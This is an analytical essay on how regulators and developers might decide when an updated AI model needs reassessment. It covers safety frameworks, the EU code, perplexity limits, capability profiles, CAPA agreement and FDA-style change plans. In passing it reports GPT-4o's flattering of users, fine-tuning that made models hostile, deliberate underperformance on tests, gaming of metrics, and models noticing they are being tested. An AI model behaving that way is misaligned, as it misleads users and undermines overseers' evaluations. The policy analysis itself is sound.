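OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing the GPT-4o update. The new version covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and left it to other policies. Persuasion was the category closest to the update's problem, which was flattery. In its second explanation of the update, the company confirmed that it ran its tests for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, only on "potentially frontier" models.

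OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework also gives a change in capabilities as its example of a reason to update a model's report. The company's promise to let bad behaviour block a release fits the GPT-4o case much better, but it appears in a blog post and leaves OpenAI to decide what behaviour is bad enough to do so.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions get another if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The same revision added harmful manipulation to the abilities the company monitors. A DeepMind model that became more flattering would still not be reassessed unless someone counted flattery as a new capability, which would be a loose use of the term.

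These policies emphasise capability because they exist to prevent catastrophes, and a model that cannot help build a weapon will not do so however agreeable it becomes. If every change in tone led to months of biological testing, developers would either stop improving their models or stop taking the policies seriously. That is a good reason to keep the most demanding tests for large gains in capability, but it doesn't justify having no fixed trigger for less demanding tests of behaviour.

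### The code of practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice covers more kinds of change. Developers who sign it must give the EU AI Office a model report, which explains why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The chapter's examples are:

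- a condition has occurred that the developer had itself named as one that would undermine the justification
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (such as the tools it can use) have changed materially, for instance through further post-training
- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss
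- new evidence or better methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong

A developer that changes a model deliberately must complete the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it defines in advance, for example by time, training compute or stage of development.

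The second example describes the GPT-4o update well, because the update changed a propensity through further post-training and the example applies regardless of how much compute was used. However, the code did not exist in April 2025, and even if it had, it probably would not have made OpenAI hold the update back.

The change must bear on systemic risk, and it is debatable whether the GPT-4o update did. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, but in the code it refers to the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, and GPT-4o agreed with people without any strategy. Still, a model that encourages bad decisions among hundreds of millions of users could do harm on a very large scale, and a regulator could reasonably call that a systemic risk.

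The larger difficulty is how little the developer may know at the time. OpenAI expected a subtle change and had good test results, so it could have truthfully said that it had no reasonable grounds to think its assessment was undermined. It had such grounds by Sunday, but the model was already in use. The only earlier warning was the testers' unease, and it is unclear whether a feeling that something is "slightly off" amounts to reasonable grounds.

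The code also has a lighter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which it calls a safe reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, or have been on the market before the chapter came out, and the developer must know it well. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause systemic harm.
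- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models, including in their propensities and safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

A developer that meets these conditions does not have to bring in independent evaluators and can skip the six-monthly update. That is sensible for a model that differs only slightly from a safe one. But the updated GPT-4o might have qualified, with the previous version as its reference. Its benchmark scores may not have risen, and OpenAI did not yet know that the model had become more sycophantic. The third condition would have excluded it only after a test for sycophancy had shown the change.

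### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 the leading developers began to argue about another measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that they use it to compare their models. His aim was to slow development at dangerous points, not to decide when a modified model is new, but a measure of how far a model has advanced might also show how far an update has changed it.

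To find a model's perplexity, a developer takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Then:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

If the text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08, and the average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39. Perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. Researchers also use the term "pre-training loss" for a model's log-perplexity after its first stage of training.

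OpenAI measured its models on code from its internal codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*. Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and expects more such abilities at about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody crosses until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* repeated the proposal on 30 November and suggested that the conditions for passing the first limit focus on how well people can monitor a model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

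Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects better methods. A developer who finds a more efficient way to pre-train a model gets a lower perplexity without using more operations. This matters more than outsiders had realised. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If that figure includes everything the state laws count, those models are not "frontier models" in California and will not be in New York or Illinois.

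The scores can also show changes in the rate of improvement. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Comparing different developers' scores is harder. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the result depends on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total of 90 on the logarithmic scale. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their averages per token are 0.9 and about 1.13. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but developers would still need a common text that none of their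 models had trained on.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and thought loss was an excellent research tool but had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

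| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Pachocki had acknowledged part of this in his essay, where he lists among perplexity's weaknesses that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity score.

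Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that developers could adjust training so that the loss looked worse while the model was no weaker, at almost no cost. A developer might, for example, leave some code out of the training data until after the measurement.

The third is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In its latest models, automated scores for misalignment fell as the pre-trained model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that larger models are also more aware of being tested, which could explain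 some of the improvement.

The GPT-4o update supports Kaplan's first and third points. OpenAI changed the reward and got a model that behaved worse, which a measure taken before reinforcement learning could not have shown. If the old and new versions used the same pre-trained model, their perplexity at that stage was identical. The update included "fresher data", but OpenAI does not explain at what stage it added this, so the two perplexities may have differed slightly. Measuring the finished model would not have helped much, because a model can start flattering its users without becoming worse at predicting OpenAI's code.

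Kaplan would add three measures to pre-training loss: a score for capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies to check figures for unreleased models. These steps would have detected the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 but not the April update. OpenAI could have caught that update with a set of test conversations in which the user was wrong but wanted to be told they were right.

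## A proposal to measure behaviour directly

A regulator could compare what a model does before and after a modification, instead of counting the operations used to make it. The Commission's general test of a "significant change" seems to require such a comparison, but the guidelines don't explain how to make one. Lorenzo Pacchiardi, John Burden, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo propose a method in the study that also listed which techniques modify a model and which don't.

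Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, but it does not state the Commission's position. The Joint Research Centre (2025) released it with five other outside studies in October 2025, three months after the guidelines, and expects the studies to inform later policy. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat behaviour as one factor among several, and accept that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. They open with the example of a developer that builds a new version of its own model, a case the Commission's guidelines normally exempt.

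### Capability profiles

A capability profile is a list of scores for broad abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues take theirs from a companion study by the same four researchers. In it, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, choose four abilities:

- attention and search, or finding the relevant items in a mass of information
- comprehension and expression
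- learning and abstraction, such as working out a rule from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The scores come from ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of tests that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. ADeLe contains 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. GPT-4o rated every question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, following a written description of each level. A puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone has secretly moved might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. Each level is meant to be solvable by about a tenth as many people as the level below.

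To measure one ability, an evaluator groups the questions by their level on that scale and leaves out any that are harder in some other respect. The evaluator then finds the model's success rate at each level and fits a smooth curve. The ability score is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

Unlike an average, this score does not depend on how many hard questions the test includes. Llama answered 62% of the relevant science questions correctly. If the test had included many more level 5 questions, that average could have fallen below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level, and therefore its ability score, would have stayed the same.

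### Adding up the differences

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider two ways to turn a pair of profiles into one number. The L1 distance adds up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. The L-infinity distance takes only the largest difference:

L1 = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + … + |change in ability n|

L-infinity = the largest of these changes

The table applies both to two invented modifications of the same model.

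| | Attention | Comprehension | Learning | Reasoning | L1 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | | |
| Altered model A | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Altered model B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the L1 distance would make both altered models new, and the L-infinity distance only model B.

The researchers prefer L1 because it counts changes in every ability and because successive changes add up. Suppose one company raises a model's reasoning score by 0.5 and another then raises its comprehension score by 0.3. The L1 distance from the original is 0.8, the sum of the two steps. The L-infinity distance is still 0.5, which leaves out the second company's change. L1 would therefore give a clear result for a chain of modifications, unlike the one-third rule.

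The steps add up only if they don't cancel each other. If the second company undoes the first company's change, the distance from the original model returns to zero, although the total compute keeps growing. This is an advantage of measuring distance when the question is how the final model differs from the original.

L1 also adds up measurement errors, so if each of the four scores is off by 0.1, an unchanged model can appear to have moved by 0.4. Burden and colleagues report average scores across the four abilities of 3.63 for Llama's 90-billion-parameter model and 3.73 for the 405-billion one. The L1 distance between them is therefore at least 4 × 0.10 = 0.4, and errors of 0.1 per score could produce a distance of 0.4 on their own. GPT-4o averaged 3.90 and OpenAI's o1 averaged 5.33, so they are at least 5.7 apart. Those two had about the same pre-training loss, so much of that distance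 probably comes from reinforcement learning.

Choosing four abilities also leaves out ADeLe's five knowledge scales. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect using fewer scales to reduce sensitivity only a little. But fine-tuning a model on how to grow dangerous pathogens might change its knowledge a great deal while barely changing its general reasoning. The researchers mention that gaining or losing such knowledge could affect whether a model has systemic risk, but their study leaves that question out.

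### Comparing individual answers

The study's other measure uses CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to compare the two models' answers question by question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced CAPA in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to study whether AI models that grade other models favour those that make mistakes similar to their own. They found that the grading models do.

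Simple agreement is misleading because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on about 81% of questions. CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) ÷ (number of options − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. For a well-calibrated model, this average equals its accuracy. The first term of the expected agreement covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers questions on which both happen to choose the same wrong option.

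Take two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions and whose observed agreement is 0.85:

- Expected agreement: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.653
- CAPA: (0.85 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.57

So the models achieve 57% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A score of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and a negative score means they agree less than that.

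CAPA also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas a count of answers that flip between right and wrong leaves these out. To account for confidence, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option in a question and adds the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each picked an answer at random according to its probabilities.

This is a problem for detecting modifications. Suppose a model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and divides the other 0.2 equally among three wrong options. Its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.8² + 3 × (0.2 ÷ 3)² ≈ 0.653. The expected agreement is the same, so CAPA is 0, as if the copy were an unrelated model.

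Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest treating an altered model as new if CAPA falls below a fixed threshold. An unchanged model could then count as new if it is often unsure. A regulator could avoid this by first scoring the original against itself, or by using the simpler version of CAPA, which looks only at each model's chosen answer and gives an exact copy a score of 1. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the version with probabilities where it is available, because Goel and colleagues found it more informative about how models affect each other.

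### When the measures disagree

Many of a model's answers can change while its capability profile stays the same. Suppose the original gets half of the level 4 reasoning questions right, and the altered model gets the other half right. Both score 4 for reasoning, although their results differ on every level 4 question. Rounding weights can have this effect to a lesser degree. The 4-bit version of Clef kept its accuracy, but many of its answers changed.

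The level at which a model succeeds half the time can also move when few of its answers change. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them at level 4. The original model gets nearly everything right at level 3 but only 10 of the 50 questions at level 4. The altered model gets those 10 and 30 more right, and answers every other question as before. Only 3% of the answers have changed, but the model's 50% success level has moved from below 4 to above it.

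Pacchiardi and colleagues call the choice between the measures normative. They lean towards profiles, because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do and a profile shows changes across many tasks. They recommend CAPA when a regulator cares about a narrow domain and can choose tests for it. Preferring profiles seems reasonable for deciding whether a model has become broadly more capable, but individual answers may matter more to a hospital or an employer using a compressed model.

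### Compute as one proxy among several

Testing every altered model thoroughly would be a lot of work, so the study also considers proxies, which are facts about the modification that might predict how much behaviour changed. These are compute, financial cost, the amount and variety of data, and direct measures of the alteration's strength, such as how far the weights moved. A regulator could measure any of them in absolute terms or relative to the original model, as the one-third rule does with compute.

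The table shows which proxies the researchers think suit which kinds of alteration. Unlearning means trying to remove particular information from a model, and pruning means deleting some of its weights or parts.

| Alteration | Money | Compute | Amount of data | Variety of data | Other measures of strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Size of the update, number of parameters changed |
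| Distillation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same, plus features of the teacher model |
| Unlearning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strength of unlearning |
| Pruning | Yes | Yes | Depends on method | Depends on method | Strength of pruning |
| Quantisation | No | No | No | No | Strength of quantisation |

Rounding a model's weights takes so little compute that the amount is not a useful measure of how much the rounding changes the model. The number of bits per weight is a more promising proxy.

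A "yes" in the table means only that somebody could measure the quantity, and Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that one threshold could work for every method. LoRA changes a model with less compute than full fine-tuning, so the same compute can have different effects. The direction of the change also matters, because removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. A little fine-tuning on wrong answers sharply lowered models' mathematics scores, and a similar amount of training on correct answers would not normally raise them as much. A compute threshold suited to adding new skills could therefore miss a lot of damage.

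The study concludes that nobody can link a proxy to changes in behaviour without experiments. The Commission cited none for its one-third figure.

### Testing a proxy

Pacchiardi and colleagues set out a protocol for these experiments, to be repeated for each common type of alteration:

1. Choose the quantities that describe the alteration, such as the number of training tokens or the bits per weight.
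2. Design experiments that vary them systematically.
3. Apply the alterations to several models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If the chosen quantities predict the movement well enough, set a threshold for them that corresponds to the threshold for the profile.

They suggest starting with the most popular methods, including LoRA, distillation and quantisation. For example, they would round the weights of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits and run the ADeLe tests on every version. These would be poor choices now, because a model that starts near zero has little ability to lose. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, averaged only 0.90 on the four abilities.

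Nobody appears to have published results from the protocol as written. The closest experiment is by Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation*. They damaged eight models in seven ways, including two pruning methods and the quantisation method GPTQ, and tested them on 16 tasks. They did not use ADeLe, but they asked a similar question, whether the losses are predictable.

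They describe the results with a simple formula:

share of original performance left ≈ e^(−fragility × strength of damage)

Each task has its own fragility, and the strength of the damage is the same for every task. If the strength is 0.5, a task with a fragility of 1 keeps about 61% of its original performance above chance, and a task with a fragility of 2 keeps about 37%.

Within a model, the order in which tasks failed under random damage largely predicted the order under pruning and quantisation, with a median correlation of 0.875. To predict how much performance would remain, however, Wang and Bagci had to test the compressed model on four tasks and estimate the strength from the results. Their predictions for the other 12 tasks were then off by a median of 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 if they assumed that every task declined equally. They had aimed for an error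 of at most 10 points, though two runs of the same random damage differed by almost 12.

This suggests a compromise between relying on a proxy and running thousands of questions. A modifier could run a short test and use known fragilities to estimate the rest. Fragilities borrowed from other model families worked almost as well as the model's own. But under GPTQ, the order of fragilities in one model was almost uncorrelated with the order in another (a median correlation of 0.095). The pattern also did not hold reliably for long tasks such as writing code. The experiment covered only damage, so it cannot show whether a short test would reveal what a model has gained from fine-tuning.

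### How well the profiles predict performance

A profile is worth measuring only if it helps predict what a model will do on other tasks. The best evidence on this is the later version of the ADeLe paper, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), which covers 15 models.

For example, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers scored between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It got 90.5% right on a benchmark of school mathematics whose typical question needs level 2 or below, but 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems at around levels 4 and 5. Both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, and the model's profile explains why its results differ.

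The researchers also trained a program to predict whether a given model would answer a given question correctly, using only the question's ratings. They scored the program by how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions matched it on familiar questions but did worse on new ones.

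These are good results, but they don't directly test the proposal. The program learned from thousands of past answers from each model, whereas the proposed distance uses only four scores. It also predicted the performance of one model at a time, not the difference between an original and an altered version. DeepSeek had made four of the 15 models from Qwen models, but the 15 didn't include those originals, so the data contain no before-and-after comparison for them. Running ADeLe on the four originals would be an easy first test.

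### Where to draw the line

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure. They say that setting one is mostly a policy choice, and that a regulator would need data on how many altered models would exceed each possible threshold. That is fair, and the Commission's choice of one third is a policy choice too. But a company can calculate its compute share before it starts modifying a model. It can measure a profile only after it has finished, so with a behavioural threshold it might not know until then whether it had become a provider.

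Any threshold also depends on one step meaning roughly the same on every scale and at every level, so that a rise from 2 to 3 in comprehension counts as much as a rise from 4 to 5 in reasoning. The tenfold steps in difficulty are a rule of thumb that the researchers have not yet checked against large numbers of people. Burden and colleagues suggest such a check but point out that a simple version would need about 100,000 participants for the top levels, so they propose estimating those levels from easier questions or recruiting experts.

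### The choice of tests

CAPA depends heavily on which questions the evaluator asks. Profiles depend less on that choice because they account for each question's difficulty, but they still need enough questions at the right levels. ADeLe has very few good questions at level 5 and above. The 5.33 average for o1, a model from 2024, already relies on extending the curve beyond the available questions, and the most capable models have improved a great deal since. Zhou and colleagues plan to add higher levels without changing the lower ones, so that old scores would stay valid.

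How much damage a test shows also depends on the format of its questions. In Wang and Bagci's experiment, the same tasks were about 1.5 times as fragile under random damage when the model had to write the answer as when it chose from a list, and about eight times as fragile when it had to write the answer twice in a set layout. CAPA works best with multiple-choice questions, so it could miss damage that users would notice in written answers.

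A modifier that wants to avoid a provider's duties would also have reason to make the change look small. Burden and colleagues recommend fixing the test conditions and controlling access to the questions, so that developers cannot train on them or make a model underperform on purpose. Their advice is about deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but it applies equally to measuring how much a model has changed.

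### Propensities

Capability profiles miss most of the effect of the fine-tuning experiments that made models hostile, because ability scores barely changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave this to later work.

Three of them have since helped to develop a way to measure propensities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each question a lower and an upper limit, between which a propensity helps the model to succeed:

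chance of success ∝ σ(a × (propensity − lower limit)) × σ(a × (upper limit − propensity))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a sets how sharply the chance changes near each limit. In the earlier choice between a certain $10 and two gambles, the limits for risk aversion are about −3 and 1. A model at −1 will probably choose well, while one at −5 is too reckless and one at 3 is too cautious. Removing the upper limit gives the usual formula for a capability, where more is always better.

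A regulator could therefore put capabilities and propensities in one profile. If fine-tuning moved a model's risk aversion from 0 to 2, that would add 2 to the L1 distance. Somebody would still have to decide which propensities to include, and whether one level of risk aversion should count as much as one level of reasoning. The method has so far covered only four propensities, which do not include hostility or deception.

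### The cost of testing

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that measuring behaviour may be "moderately burdensome", but they argue that the same tests could also show whether a model is general-purpose, so a developer might need to run them anyway. They add that once experiments have validated a proxy, many modifiers could use it instead of the tests. A shorter test would also reduce the burden, and Zhou and colleagues got consistent results from ADeLe-Light, a smaller selection of the questions.

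Zhou and colleagues let most models write up to 2,000 tokens per answer, so the full set takes at most about 32 million tokens. Generating them with the 8-billion-parameter example model, at two operations per weight per token, would take about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. That is about a tenth of the compute for fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, but about six times the compute for using LoRA on 5,400 examples of 500 tokens each. Reasoning models need more compute because they write much longer answers, and other models need compute to grade the answers. The modifier also needs the original model's profile, though the original developer could publish it once for everyone.

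This is practical for a company that modifies a model once, but harder if the model keeps learning while people use it. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues say that evaluators should ideally test such a system after every adaptation, but that this is infeasible when it adapts often and differently for each user. They propose letting copies learn in a test environment before release, to see what behaviour they could develop, and then forecasting how each released copy will change.

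## Changes declared in advance

A regulator can review a set of changes to a model before they happen, instead of testing the model after every change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical software. It judges unplanned changes by what they could do to patients, regardless of how much work or computation went into them. In November 2026, two researchers tested whether developers of language models could declare where an update would act and then show that it had acted only there.

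### The FDA's test for software changes

Many medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is equivalent to one already on sale. After changing the device, the manufacturer must file another if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to its intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this test.

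A manufacturer probably does not need to make a new submission if a change only strengthens cybersecurity or only restores the software to the specification the FDA last cleared. Otherwise, the manufacturer asks whether the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that existing safeguards do not control, whether it requires new safeguards against such harm, and whether it could significantly affect how well the device works clinically. If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the manufacturer probably needs to make a new submission.

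The manufacturer must consider improvements as well as losses, and must look for unintended effects. It must file a submission if the risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, even if the new version passes every routine test.

The FDA also addresses the problem of successive changes, which the European Commission's one-third rule leaves unresolved. A manufacturer compares each new version with the one in its most recently cleared submission, not with the version just before it. Ten small changes can therefore together require a new submission, even if none would have required one alone.

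The FDA notes that unintended effects are less likely in software built from separate modules. A neural network offers little of this protection, because it uses many of the same weights to answer questions about medicine, law and other subjects. A developer who meant to change only the medical answers cannot assume that the legal ones stayed the same.

### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer that expects to keep updating its software can include a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to sell the device. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain:

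- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their impact

The December 2024 version adds that the protocol should set the criteria for passing each test in advance, and that the impact assessment should cover benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it, which would otherwise need a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

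Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious skin lesions and wants to retrain it every year on new photographs. Its plan might allow new training images but no new diseases, and require each version to detect at least 95% of melanomas in photographs from clinics that supplied no training data. A version that passes can go on sale. If the company also wants the software to recognise psoriasis, it has to make a new submission to the FDA.

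One early example is Caption Guidance, which helps nurses and other staff who are not ultrasound specialists take images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for later modifications. Congress added such plans to federal law in December 2022. Under that law, the FDA can set performance requirements for changes made under a plan and can require the manufacturer to notify the agency if the device stops working as intended.

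Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. These systems need a new conformity assessment (a check that they meet the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as substantial. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so a company that fine-tunes a language model cannot use it to avoid a model provider's duties.

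Usama and Qadir (2026) point out in *Where Did the Update Go?* that both arrangements need evidence that an update did what its developer had declared and nothing else. They knew of no method that supplied such evidence for language models, so they proposed one.

### Scope, leakage and certificates

In their method, the developer declares a scope before training. The scope is the set of questions on which the update may change the model's answers. The developer also publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that would no longer match if anybody edited the text. Without this step, a developer could train the model first and then write a scope that covered whatever had changed.

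After training, the developer gives the same questions to the old and new models and calculates:

leakage = out-of-scope questions with a changed answer ÷ all out-of-scope questions

One update that Usama and Qadir tested was meant to improve a model's medical answers. Out of every 1,000 questions, 184 were medical, and the update changed the answers to about 41 of those and 81 of the other 816. Its leakage, the share of non-medical answers that changed, was 81 ÷ 816, or 9.9%. Only about a third of all the changes (41 of 122) were in scope.

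Measuring leakage doesn't require knowing the right answers, which helps because a company rarely has an answer key for its customers' questions. But this also means that improvements outside the scope count as leakage. The size of the scope matters too, since a developer could avoid all leakage without promising anything by declaring every possible question in scope.

A certificate is a claim that leakage is below a chosen limit, with a known chance of being wrong. Suppose the limit and the acceptable chance of error are both 5%. If the true leakage were 5%, the chance that 59 randomly chosen out-of-scope questions would all keep their old answers would be 0.95^59, or about 4.85%. A developer who decided in advance to test 59 questions and found no changes could issue the certificate.

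Developers want to watch the results come in and stop when they have enough. This makes an ordinary statistical test unreliable, because each extra look gives the update another chance to pass by luck. In Usama and Qadir's simulations, repeated checking with an ordinary test wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, when the error rate was supposed to be at most 5%. Their own tests stay valid however often the developer looks, but they need more questions. For a 2% limit and an update with no leakage, one test needs 172 questions and another needs 451, while the theoretical minimum is 149. The number of questions needed rises steeply as leakage approaches the limit.

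A limit on all changes, in scope or not, could reject a useful update. One of the updates was meant to change how a model classified news, and those intended changes affected 2.1% of all its answers. It would have failed a 2% limit on total change even if no answers outside its scope had changed.

### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir trained 256 variants of Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Their training methods included LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news.

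The medical and legal updates each used 2,000 questions on their subject. A third update used 2,000 news articles to teach the model a company policy of filing science and technology stories under business. The table shows the results for LoRA on two of the models.

| Model and update | In-scope answers changed (%) | Leakage (%) | Share of changes in scope (%) | Accuracy outside scope (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
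| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 22.1 | 9.9 | 33.5 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, legal | 24.2 | 9.5 | 24.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news policy | 23.7 | 21.8 | 9.7 | −10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 23.8 | 15.9 | 25.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 35.9 | 15.6 | 22.3 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news policy | 25.4 | 30.5 | 7.6 | −11.0 |

Across these kinds of LoRA update, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were in scope. For the medical and legal updates, an accuracy test would have missed most of the out-of-scope changes. The medical update to Qwen raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points, but it changed 9.9% of the answers there, and 7.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Rounding a model's weights has a similar effect.

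Ten models that other people had fine-tuned and published also gave different answers from their base models, on 6% to 14% of the questions, while accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. One adaptation to Russian changed 14.1% of the answers, although the questions were in English.

The news update leaked into other questions partly because the model had learned to prefer the letter C, a cause its developer might not have thought of. In the training questions, "Business" was always option C and "Science/Technology" was always option D. More than 80% of the model's changed answers outside the news questions moved to C. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, Qwen's leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% and the damage to accuracy disappeared.

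An attempt to teach Qwen 400 false facts had much worse side effects. Every training target was an option that the original model considered false. The model learned to avoid its old answers everywhere and changed 98% of them outside the scope. Its accuracy there fell to 7.6%, well below the 28.6% it would have got by guessing.

A description of an update is therefore a poor guide to which answers it will change. Usama and Qadir asked a language model which questions fell within each update's scope, and its ratings predicted the out-of-scope changes no better than chance. Whether the original model had been close to choosing another option was a much better predictor for the medical and legal updates. A trial run with a quarter of the training also predicted the changes well in most cases. But even with such a forecast, a developer would have had to declare 19% to 40% of all questions in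 scope to keep leakage to 5%.

### KL divergence as a predictor

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. To compare an updated model with the original on one question, take each option's probability in both models and add up:

KL = sum of p(original) × ln(p(original) ÷ p(updated))

Suppose the original gives option A a probability of 0.8 and option B 0.2. Here are two possible updates:

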